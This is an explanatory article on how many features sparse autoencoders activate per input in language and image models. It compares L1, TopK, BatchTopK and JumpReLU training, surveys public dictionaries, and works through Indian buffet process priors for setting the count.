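# How Many Concepts a Model Uses per Input, and What Should Set That Number

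## Counting the features active on an input

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers before it produces an output. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One of their main methods rewrites such a list as a sum of a few *features*, which are concepts or properties that the network represents internally. The features come from a dictionary that may hold a million entries, and the number of entries in the sum is the *active count*. Anyone who uses the method needs a value for this count, but researchers disagree about what should determine it and whether it describes the network at all.

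### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for the token, typically a few thousand numbers long, called the token's *activation* at that layer. The individual entries, or neurons, rarely have a single clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

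Directions have proved easier to interpret. Under the *linear representation hypothesis*, each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and the activation on a given input is the sum of the directions for the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly the concept applies:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the activation, d₁ to dₘ are the directions of the model's m features, and z₁ to zₘ are the features' strengths, nearly all of which are zero on any one input. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and perhaps a few more, out of a very large number of available directions.

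The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) reports a similar test on images. Adding an image model's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball gave a vector close to the one for a picture of both together. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat. Across ten such examples, the summed vectors matched better than a baseline, but summed raw pixels did not.

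In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are best represented as directions, from a weak version, that only some are. They find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, including concepts that spread over several interacting subspaces. Counting directions does not give the number of concepts of this kind.

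### Superposition and its price

A space of a few thousand dimensions can hold only a few thousand directions at right angles to one another, but language models appear to represent far more concepts than that. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, they do this by letting the directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then rebuild them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions.

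Overlap causes *interference*, which means that a feature that is present also registers faintly as other features. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Projecting the activation onto a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature's strength. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, each reads 1.31, because part of its neighbour points the same way. The three absent features read below zero, and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them, so the interference does only mild damage in this case.

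The readings are worse when the two features present lie 144 degrees apart instead of being neighbours. Each then has a reading of 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62. When all five features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present.

How often such collisions happen depends on how rare the features are. The smallest case worked through in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) has two features sharing a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down. A ReLU readout gets both right except when both are present. If each appears independently on one input in a hundred, both appear together on one input in ten thousand.

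Real models have many more dimensions. The number of directions that fit under any fixed limit on overlap grows exponentially with the dimension, and the typical overlap between two random directions shrinks as one over its square root, as *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes. In 4,096 dimensions that is about 0.016, against 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon. But small overlaps add up when many features are present at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many dimensions are needed to limit this interference. If at most k features are present on any input, each with strength at most 1, then keeping every overlap below ε/k keeps the error in each reading below ε, because each interfering feature contributes less than ε/k. Directions that meet this condition exist once the number of dimensions is of the order of k² log m, where m is the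 total number of features. The paper also proves that no linear readout can do much better.

In that formula, the number of dimensions needed grows much faster with k, the number of features active at once, than with m, the total number of features. Going from a thousand features to a million doubles log m, and so doubles the dimensions needed, while doubling k quadruples them. Non-linear methods from *compressed sensing*, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, reduce the requirement to the order of k log(m/k), which still rises roughly in proportion to k. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the resulting order of sizes in superposition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

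These results show that a network could use superposition, but it is less certain that large language models do. Superposition would produce neurons that respond to unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can also arise without it, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, one can try to learn the list from a large store of recorded activations. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network with two parts. The *encoder* takes an activation x and computes a value for each unit of the dictionary:

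a = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

The *decoder* turns those values back into an approximate activation:

x̂ = Da + b

The matrices E and D and the vectors b and c are learned during training. Each column of D is a direction, and the corresponding unit is a *latent*. The latents make up the *dictionary*. The *reconstruction error* is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors, ‖x − x̂‖².

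Training has to limit how many latents are on as well as shrink that error. Otherwise, an autoencoder with many more latents than dimensions could copy every activation perfectly by switching on a large share of its latents, and the copy would explain nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), one of the first applications to language models, therefore added a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' values. A heavier penalty leaves fewer latents on but increases the error. Bricken and colleagues used the same kind of penalty on a layer with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

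An autoencoder's latents need not correspond one-to-one with the model's features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, imagine someone with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person wants to mention a tree on its own. In the same way, one active latent can stand for two features in the model.

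### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

Take an invented dictionary of eight latents and run five tokens through it. The cells hold the latents' values.

| Token | country | North America | starts with C | noun | person's name | tennis | past tense | number word | Active count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| France | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
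| carrot | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Nadal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| walked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1 |

The *dictionary size* is eight. The researcher chose it before training, and it doesn't change with the text, so it includes "number word" even though that feature was never active. The *active count* is the number of features active on a single input: four for "Canada" and one for "walked". The *mean active count* is the average over all five tokens, 12 divided by 5, or 2.4. L0 stands for the number of non-zero entries in a vector, but papers usually use it to report this mean.

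The table does not show how many features *the model itself* used on each token. At "Canada", the model may also have represented that many people there speak French. If so, its own count would be at least five, but the dictionary has no latent for that feature, so the missing part would appear in the reconstruction error. A different dictionary might have one latent for "North American country" in place of two separate ones, which would lower the active count to three without any change in the model.

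In real dictionaries, size and active count can vary almost independently. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives measurements for published SAEs on layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B. The mean active count per token is 31.0 with about 32,000 latents and 35.3 with 128,000, while the share of variance left unexplained falls from 40 to 33 percent. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for the Qwen models, includes dictionaries for Qwen3-8B that all have 64,000 latents but use either 50 or 100 of them at a time.

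A mean can also mislead about single inputs, because a few tokens that activate very many latents will raise it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) checks for this in dictionaries that decompose the vectors a model uses to score each possible next token. The counts in these dictionaries are much higher. Counts for individual tokens cluster near medians of 734 for Pythia-6.9B and 599 for OLMo-2-7B, so the high average does not come from a small group of dense tokens. The paper treats raw means as not comparable between dictionaries of different sizes, and also reports the percentage of the dictionary in use.

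No such check exists for the model's own count. Peng and colleagues take the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" and list what a good representation should make available: the text is about tennis, it mentions Djokovic, it mentions Nadal, it concerns a championship match, the event took place in England, the victory was decisive, "and so on". Their theory assumes that some limit K holds for every input, but inspecting the headline does not reveal where the list ends. They describe the model's total number of features as unknown and probably very large. Researchers can compare an SAE's active count with the true one only in synthetic data, where they plant the features themselves.

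### What should fix the count

*gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google's documentation for a set of SAEs on one of its Gemma models, offers target mean counts of 10–20, 30–60 or 60–150 active latents and recommends the middle range for most tasks. A user can therefore describe the same activation with around fifteen latents or around a hundred. How should the user choose, and does the resulting number mean anything?

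Bricken and colleagues raised the second half of that question in early SAE work, asking whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. They took no side, though they thought that finding similar features in different models hinted at something real. If features are only a description, there may be no true count for an SAE to match.

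Researchers' answers fall into five views:

1. The count is a setting that the researcher tunes for the purpose at hand, either directly, as in TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest latents, or through the strength of a penalty.
2. A Bayesian prior that allows an unlimited number of features, such as the Indian buffet process, should set the count together with the data.
3. Each model has a correct average count, which is a fact about the model that a good autoencoder should recover.
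4. Each input should set its own count, because some inputs contain more than others.
5. There is no single count to find, because the number depends on the dictionary and on what one wants the description to do.

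## First view: the count is a setting the researcher tunes

On the first view, the right count depends on what the researcher uses the dictionary for. Someone who reads an activation latent by latent wants few latents, because each one takes work to interpret. Someone who replaces the activation with its reconstruction and lets the model run on wants a small error, which takes more latents.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence for this in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, first posted in 2024. They trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. With more latents active, simple rules based on word patterns became worse at predicting when a latent would fire. But single latents became better at detecting known properties of a text, such as its sentiment, and removing one latent affected the model's predictions for fewer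 words. Both gains reversed at 512 active latents, close to the activation's 768 dimensions. The best count therefore depends on whether the researcher wants latents that are easy to explain or latents that detect known properties well.

How much interpretability is lost when the count rises also differs between models. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, trained dictionaries on image models and measured *monosemanticity*, which is high when the images that activate a latent resemble one another. In a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs, going from 32 to 128 active latents raised the share of variance explained from 78 to 84 percent, while mean monosemanticity fell from 0.35 to 0.16. In SigLIP2, a model trained on images and captions, the same change raised the variance explained from 77 to 87 percent, while monosemanticity fell only from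 0.59 to 0.56. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, likewise found that higher counts in a small Gemma model improved reconstruction without much effect on automated interpretability scores. A researcher who takes the first view therefore has to measure this trade-off on the model being studied.

### The L1 penalty

The early penalty on the latents' values controls the count only indirectly. Training minimises

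‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

The sum in brackets is the *L1 norm* of the latents' values, and the researcher sets its weight, λ. The number of active latents can vary between inputs.

However, the penalty depends on how strong the latents are as well as on how many are active. Suppose a feature is present at strength s and is represented by one latent, at right angles to all the others. The best value a for that latent minimises (s − a)² + λa, which gives a = s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ at 0.4, a feature of strength 1 gives a latent value of 0.8, and a feature of strength 0.2 gives zero. The penalty removes weak latents, as intended, but it also subtracts 0.2 from every latent that stays active, an effect called *shrinkage*.

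Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by freezing a dictionary's directions and its choice of active latents, then searching for the latent values that would reconstruct each activation best. These values tended to be higher than the encoder's in L1 dictionaries but showed no such bias in TopK dictionaries.

L1 also has a loophole. Halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the count. Researchers usually close it by fixing the length of each direction at one. Even then, λ is an awkward control because researchers don't know what count a given λ will produce until they have trained the dictionary.

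### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK replaces the penalty with a rule that sets all but the k largest of the encoder's scores to zero:

a = TopK(E(x − b))

Training then minimises the reconstruction error alone. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the method for image classification, and Gao and colleagues applied it to large language models, with dictionaries of up to 16 million latents for GPT-4. The researcher sets k directly, which makes dictionaries easy to compare, and there is no L1 penalty to cause shrinkage. But every input gets exactly k latents, however much or little it contains. Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal" and would have preferred to fix only the average.

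In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) pool all the scores from a batch of n inputs and keep the n × k largest. The researcher still chooses k, but it is now the average number of concepts per input, so a single input can use more or fewer.

An invented example with five latents, three inputs and k = 2 shows the difference.

| Input | Scores of latents 1 to 5 | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
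|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.6, 1.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 1.6, 1.1 | 1.6, 1.1 |
| C | 2.1, 1.4, 1.0, 0.7, 0.1 | 2.1, 1.4 | 2.1, 1.4, 1.0 |

Both methods keep six scores in total. TopK uses one of its six on A's 0.2 and has to drop C's 1.0, while BatchTopK keeps the 1.0 and drops the 0.2. If the directions are at right angles and the scores are accurate, dropping a score of s adds s² to the squared error. The total squared error over the three inputs is then 1.61 for TopK and 0.65 for BatchTopK.

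Pooling makes the latents active on one input depend on the other inputs in its batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the pooling with a fixed threshold, equal to the smallest surviving score in each batch, averaged over many batches. In their GPT-2 dictionary, some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the lowest counts were for the marker that opens each text, where the model has not yet read anything but a TopK dictionary would still use all k latents.

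### JumpReLU

BatchTopK ends up with one threshold for the whole dictionary. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, applied to sparse autoencoders, learns a separate threshold θᵢ for each latent. If pᵢ is the encoder's score for latent i, then

aᵢ = pᵢ if pᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

Plain ReLU lets through every positive score, but a latent often gets a small positive score when its feature is absent. Subtracting a constant from all its scores would remove these false alarms but make the genuine activations too small. The threshold removes the false alarms and leaves larger scores unchanged.

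The training loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λL, where L is the number of active latents on the input. The researcher sets λ, and the count varies between inputs. A small change in a threshold usually leaves the active set unchanged but occasionally changes it abruptly, so ordinary gradient descent has no slope to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use the scores near the threshold to estimate how the *average* loss over many inputs would change as the threshold moves. By their formula, a threshold stops moving when the borderline activations reduce the error by λ on average, so λ is a penalty per active latent, in units of squared error.

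In the idealised example above, a score of s is worth keeping if s² exceeds λ. Setting λ to 0.64 puts every threshold at 0.8, and JumpReLU keeps the same six scores as BatchTopK. In a real dictionary, the directions overlap and some latents have noisier scores than others, so the best threshold can differ between latents. If the fourth latent had a threshold of 0.5, input C would use four latents.

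A price is a clear thing to set, but it doesn't tell the researcher what count to expect. For counts near 16, Bussmann and colleagues used a λ of 0.004 on GPT-2 and 0.02 on Gemma 2 2B. McDougall and colleagues made the target explicit by replacing λL with

λ(2/L\*)(L − L\*)²

where L\* is the count they want. The penalty grows when the count is too low as well as when it is too high.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes from January of that year, describes another way to train JumpReLU dictionaries. With directions of length one, its sparsity penalty is

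λ[tanh(4a₁) + tanh(4a₂) + … + tanh(4aₘ)]

The tanh function rises steeply from zero and levels off at one. A latent with value 0.1 adds 0.38λ to the penalty, a latent with value 1 adds 0.999λ, and a latent with value 2 adds almost the same amount. The penalty is therefore close to a count of active latents, but it still has a slope at small values that training can use. A second, very small penalty on latents that stay off helps prevent them from staying off permanently.

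Training starts with roughly 10,000 latents active on each input and λ at zero. λ then rises steadily, reaching a suggested value of 20 at the last step. Unlike Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Anthropic uses the estimated slopes to adjust all the autoencoder's parameters, not just the thresholds.

The notes included no benchmarks, and few people adopted the method at first. A later LessWrong post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, compared it with the original JumpReLU method. In the post author's experience, the original needed about two billion tokens of training, and changing λ seemed to do nothing for the first billion or so. With Anthropic's version, changing λ changed the count, as it does with L1. On Gemma 2 2B, Anthropic's version also detected concepts better than BatchTopK when the mean active count was high.

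### The sparsity-reconstruction curve

Any method can lower its error by activating more latents, so comparing errors makes sense only at equal counts. Researchers therefore train several dictionaries of the same size at different counts and plot the error against the mean active count, which gives a falling curve. If one method's curve lies below another's throughout, that method reconstructs better at any count the user might choose.

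The vertical axis can be the share of variance left unexplained, or how much the language model's predictions worsen when the reconstruction replaces the activation. On Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU at least as good as TopK and often slightly better. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK did better than TopK at 16, 32 and 64 latents, and better than JumpReLU on GPT-2. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at all three counts, but it worsened the model's predictions less only at 16.

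The curve is useful for ranking methods but offers little help in choosing a point along it. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error as a function of dictionary size and k. In this formula, the error falls smoothly as k grows, and there is no level at which extra latents stop helping. A larger k reduces even the error that would remain however large the dictionary became. The formula applies only while k is far below the number of dimensions, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number.

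A better position on the curve also doesn't guarantee a better dictionary. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, a dictionary of unlimited size could have one latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with a single active latent, but researchers would learn nothing from it about the model's structure. The third view draws on a proof that a wrong dictionary can have a better position on the curve than a right one, even at realistic sizes.

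Explained variance can make a dictionary look better than it is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines models in which a few enormous values make one direction account for nearly all the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a TopK dictionary with 64 active latents explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

The same work trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 several times from different random starting points. Of the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions, only 6.4 percent had a close match in another run. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss raised that share to 94.9 percent. The mean count fell only from 64 to 63.5, and the error hardly changed. The two sets of dictionaries would therefore sit at practically the same point on a sparsity-reconstruction curve, although those trained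 with the penalty are far more reproducible.

### What the makers of public dictionaries chose

Most researchers download a dictionary instead of training their own, so they use a count that someone else chose. Google DeepMind (2025) released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries in December 2025. Two large collections for Alibaba's Qwen models followed in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* came out in May, and the collection described in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came out in June.

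Two smaller projects trained dictionaries on Qwen models for their own experiments. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for latents that make a model reason step by step. *SAEPO* (2026) uses latents during reinforcement learning to match similar moments across a model's attempts at a task.

| Source | Models | Method | Active latents (exact or target mean) |
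|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | JumpReLU | 10 or 100 at every layer; 10, 50 or 150 at four selected layers |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | TopK | 50 or 100 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, instruction-tuned | JumpReLU | 80 or 160 |
| *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* | Qwen3-0.6B and 4B | TopK | 192 |
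| *SAEPO* | Qwen3-1.7B base | BatchTopK | 8 |
| *SAEPO* | Qwen3-4B base and OLMo-3-7B base | BatchTopK | 16 |

Counts vary widely even for a single model. *SAEPO* uses a dictionary of about 65,000 latents for Qwen3-1.7B, as do He and colleagues, but the two counts differ by a factor of ten or twenty. One used the base model and the other the instruction-tuned version, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

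On the first view, we would expect a spread like this if each maker had a particular use in mind. But the published accounts seldom connect the number to a use. *Qwen-Scope* lists its values of k in its description of training but gives no reason for them. The chain-of-thought project used a software library's default settings and tuned nothing for its particular model except the choice of layers. Like He and colleagues, McDougall and colleagues trained at several counts to plot the trade-off, and they released the different versions for users to choose from.

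He and colleagues' results also show how hard it is to choose the count from the trade-off alone. Doubling the target from 80 to 160 made little difference to the variance explained, which would favour the shorter list, but it generally improved the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the activation.

The count a researcher chooses can also affect later work. *Qwen-Scope* proposes comparing two benchmarks by which latents their questions activate, to see whether they test the same abilities. Because its dictionaries use TopK, every question contributes the same number of latents, whether it is trivial or difficult.

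### Dictionaries that overfit to their count

A user can run a TopK dictionary trained with k = 64 at 32, but it doesn't work well at 128, so the count is not a free setting after training. Gao and colleagues varied the number of latents they kept in trained TopK dictionaries. The reconstruction error fell as that number rose to k and slightly beyond it, then became substantially worse, which they described as overfitting to the value of k. The harm to the language model's predictions was milder.

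The likely cause is that TopK training uses only the k selected latents to reconstruct each input, so it doesn't directly correct the scores just below the cut. Those scores may not correspond to anything in the activation, and switching the latents on adds noise. Gao and colleagues removed the problem by training on two counts at once, adding one eighth of the error at 4k to the error at k. This made reconstruction at k slightly worse.

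In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier and colleagues start from the same problem and from the complaint that researchers choose k arbitrarily. They keep TopK but add a penalty on the scores *before* the selection, and they test two versions:

- The off-support penalty is the sum of all the scores that miss the cut. It pushes them towards zero and leaves the selected ones alone.
- The ratio penalty is the sum of all the scores divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. The square of this ratio is a rough measure of how many latents matter. Four scores of 1 give 4. Scores of 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the same sum but give about 1.7, because one latent dominates.

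Both penalties skip any latent that no input in the batch selected, because nothing would raise its scores again and a penalty would switch it off permanently. When Jacquier and colleagues applied the off-support penalty to every latent of a dictionary for the image model CLIP, the number of dead latents rose from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

The experiments covered three image models, two photograph collections and k values of 32, 64 and 128. An ordinary TopK dictionary's error rose again when the researchers kept more latents than it had trained with, as Gao and colleagues had seen in language models. With either penalty, the error stayed almost flat. When they kept fewer latents, only the ratio penalty helped, because it concentrates the reconstruction in the strongest latents. A simple classifier also needed far fewer latents to recognise what was in an image, though its accuracy with all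 the latents was unchanged.

Monosemanticity also improved in nearly every case. Reconstruction quality did not fall, partly because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty to prevent that. The off-support penalty gave the larger gains. In the vision transformer trained on labelled photographs, it raised the mean score at 32 latents from 0.35 to 0.47. For SigLIP2, the gain was only about 0.01.

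The ratio penalty gives users some freedom to change the count after training, but someone still has to choose k before training, and that choice can matter more than the penalty. In the same vision transformer, the off-support penalty raised monosemanticity at 128 latents from 0.16 to 0.19, while an ordinary TopK dictionary trained at 32 scored 0.35.

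## Second view: a prior over unlimited features should set the count

On the first view, someone picks k, λ or a target count before training. Bayesian statistics can leave the number open. The researcher starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible explanations, and updates it on the data to get a *posterior*. A *nonparametric* prior sets no upper limit on the number of features, so the posterior can include as many as the data support, both for a single input and for the whole data set.

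The standard prior of this kind is the *Indian buffet process* (IBP), which assumes that the supply of features is unlimited and that any finite collection of items shows only some of them. *The Indian Buffet Process*, a review by Griffiths and Ghahramani (2011), contrasts it with the common practice of trying several numbers of features and keeping the one that performs best, which assumes that one finite set of features describes the data correctly.

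### From K features to infinitely many

Feature use can be recorded in a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each item and a column for each feature. For a language model, an item could be the activation at one token. The sum of a row is that item's active count. The number of columns containing at least one 1 is the number of features in use, which corresponds roughly to dictionary size. The table records only whether a feature is present, and a separate prior covers its strength.

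Griffiths and Ghahramani begin with a limited number of features, K. Feature k is present on any given item with probability πₖ, and πₖ itself comes from a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1:

πₖ ~ Beta(α/K, 1)

Here α is a positive number. The mean of this distribution is α/(K + α), so an item has Kα/(K + α) features on average. With α = 2, that average is 1 when K is 2, 1.67 when K is 10 and 1.96 when K is 100. Each feature becomes rarer as K grows, fast enough to keep the average below α.

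An item has each of the K features independently with probability α/(K + α), so its number of active features follows a binomial distribution. As K grows without limit, each feature becomes very unlikely, and the binomial approaches a *Poisson* distribution with mean α. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so α sets both the average count and the spread.

The number of features in use across N items takes one more step. The probability that feature k is missing from all N of them is the average of (1 − πₖ)ᴺ over the beta distribution. For large K this comes to about

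1 − (α/K)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

The second bracket is the Nth *harmonic number*, H_N, which is close to ln N + 0.577. Each of the K features is therefore in use with probability about αH_N/K, and the number in use follows a Poisson distribution with mean αH_N. The next item raises this mean by α/(N + 1), so it adds about α/N new features on average.

With infinitely many columns, every particular table has probability zero. Griffiths and Ghahramani get round this by treating tables that differ only in the order of their columns as the same table, since the order of features means nothing. The probability then has a sensible limit:

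P = C · α^(K₊) · e^(−αH_N) · (product over features in use of (N − nₖ)!(nₖ − 1)!/N!)

K₊ is the number of features in use, nₖ is the number of items that have feature k, and C corrects for identical columns. The order of the items doesn't affect the result, a property called *exchangeability*.

### The buffet

The same distribution has a simpler description, in which customers stand for items and dishes stand for features. Customers enter an Indian restaurant one at a time and walk along a buffet with infinitely many dishes. The first customer takes a Poisson(α) number of dishes. The ith customer takes each previously tried dish with probability nₖ/i, where nₖ is the number of earlier customers who took dish k, and then tries a Poisson(α/i) number of new ones.

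The probability nₖ/i comes from the finite model. If nₖ of the first i − 1 items have feature k, the next item has it with probability (nₖ + α/K)/(i + α/K), which approaches nₖ/i as K grows.

Griffiths and Ghahramani show a sample with α = 10. The first customer took 17 dishes. The second took 7 of those and 3 new ones. The third took 3 dishes that both had tried, 5 that only the first had tried, and 2 new ones. Later customers take fewer new dishes on average, but the expected total stays the same. The ith customer takes an average of α(i − 1)/i old dishes and α/i new ones, which add up to α.

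### What the posterior found in photographs

A prior over tables must be combined with a model of how features produce data. Griffiths and Ghahramani modeled each item as a sum of directions plus random noise, much like the linear picture of an activation, except that each feature is either fully on or off. They estimated the table with *Gibbs sampling*, which revisits the cells one by one and redraws each given all the others. The probability that an item is assigned an existing feature rises with how much the feature improves the fit to that item and with how many other items have it, so a common feature needs less support from the item than a rare one. The sampler can also add new features, with a Poisson(α/N) prior on their number.

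In a first test, they built 100 noisy images of 6 by 6 pixels from four patterns, each present in an image with probability one half. The sampler started with a single feature and soon converged to four that closely matched the original patterns.

The second test used 100 webcam photographs of up to four objects: a $20 bill, a Klein bottle, a prehistoric handaxe and a mobile phone. Each object had a fixed place in the scene, but its position varied slightly because it was placed by hand. After about 100 passes, the sampler settled on roughly seven features. The four most frequent indicated perfectly which objects were in each picture, and the other three captured small differences in position.

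Even in this easy case, the number of active features did not match the number of objects. One of the four main features stood for the presence of the bill, but the other three stood for the absence of the bottle, the handaxe and the phone. A photograph of those three objects without the bill had none of the four features active, and a photograph of the bill alone would have all four. A feature that marks an object's absence can describe the scene as correctly as one that marks its presence. The prior favours explanations with few features, but it provides no way to tell which of these two opposite codes a person would find natural.

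The posterior can also show that several sets of features are reasonable. Griffiths and Ghahramani describe an analysis of people's similarity judgments for the numbers 0 to 9. Earlier methods, which looked for a single best set, had found a feature for odd numbers but not one for even numbers. Sampling from an IBP posterior produced sets containing both.

These data sets are far smaller than those used in interpretability research. A table for a million activations and 32,768 features has about 33 billion cells, and one pass of the basic sampler visits every cell whose feature appears in at least one other item. Faster approximations exist, including neural networks trained with IBP priors.

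### One number for two quantities

Suppose a researcher expects about 50 active features per token and sets α to 50. For a million tokens, H_N is about 14.4, so the expected number of features in use is 50 × 14.4, or about 720, with a standard deviation of 27. Half of these features would appear within the first 750 tokens, and by the end a new one would appear about once every 20,000 tokens.

Sparse autoencoders do not fit this pattern. The Llama dictionary mentioned earlier had about 32,000 latents, of which 31 were active on average. For the expected number of features in the one-parameter IBP to reach 32,768 after a million tokens, α must be about 2,280, which also means an average of about 2,280 active features per token. With α at 50, reaching that total would take around 10²⁸⁴ tokens. Griffiths and Ghahramani call the link between the two counts an undesirable constraint, because a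 table's sparsity and its number of columns should be able to vary separately.

They describe a two-parameter version that separates them. The ith customer takes an old dish with probability nₖ/(β + i − 1) and tries a Poisson number of new ones with mean αβ/(β + i − 1). The average active count is still α. The expected total is

α[β/β + β/(β + 1) + … + β/(β + N − 1)]

which ranges from α, when β is near zero and all items share the same features, to Nα, when β is very large and no two items share any. Setting β to 1 gives back the original process. With α at 50 and a million tokens, a β of about 68.3 gives an expected total of 32,768.

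The meaning of β is clearer from another way of building the process. Because the order of items doesn't matter, one can first draw a frequency for every feature and then draw each item independently from those frequencies. James (2014), in *Poisson Latent Feature Calculus for Generalized Indian Buffet Processes*, credits Thibaux and Jordan with the discovery, in 2007, that the frequencies come from a *beta process*. In this process, the expected number of features with a frequency between u and u + du is

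αβu⁻¹(1 − u)^(β−1) du

The total number of features is infinite, because the formula grows without limit as u approaches zero, but nearly all of them are too rare ever to appear. Multiplying the formula by u gives the features active on a typical item, and their average frequency is 1/(β + 1). In the original IBP, where β is 1, the average active feature is present on half of all items. In that case, with α at 50, about 35 features would each be present on more than half of all tokens, and they would supply 25 of the 50 features active on a typical token. With β at 68.3, the average falls to 1.4 percent of tokens.

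Even with two parameters, the total number of dishes eventually grows only as the logarithm of the number of customers. *Indian Buffet Processes with Power-law Behavior* (Teh and Görür, 2009) adds a third parameter, σ, between 0 and 1. After n customers, the probability that the next one takes an existing dish is (nₖ − σ)/(n + β), where nₖ is the number who have already taken it. Subtracting σ makes rare dishes less likely to be chosen again. For large n, the expected number of new dishes per customer falls as n^(σ−1), which is slower than 1/n, and the total grows as n^σ.

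The table compares the three versions for α = 50. The third row uses σ = 0.5 and β = 1 as an example.

| Version | Expected features after a million items | Rate of new features at that point | Features added by the second million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 720 | one per 20,000 items | 35 |
| Two parameters, β = 68.3 | 32,768 | one per 293 items | 2,370 |
| Three parameters, σ = 0.5 | 113,000 | one per 18 items | 46,700 |

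In all three, an item has 50 features on average. The active count and the total are now separate, and one can also check the predicted rate of new features against data. A burst of new features far above that rate would be surprising, so it might serve as a warning sign.

Teh and Görür tested the third parameter on words in newsgroup posts, treating each post as an item and each distinct word as a feature. The best-fitting σ was about 0.47, and the three-parameter model matched the growth of the vocabulary much better than the two-parameter one. The better fit helped little when they used the models to assign posts to newsgroups. With a fifth of the posts for training, accuracy was 79.9 percent for the three-parameter model and 78.7 percent for the two-parameter one. With three fifths, it was 85.5 percent for both.

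### Counts that have to be Poisson

None of these extensions changes the shape of the distribution of active counts. With α at 50, the prior puts about 95 percent of inputs between 36 and 64 features. Bussmann and colleagues found counts from 1 to more than 80 in their GPT-2 dictionary, and no Poisson distribution makes both ends of that range at all likely. An input can still get an unusual count in the posterior, but only if the evidence for it is strong enough to outweigh the prior.

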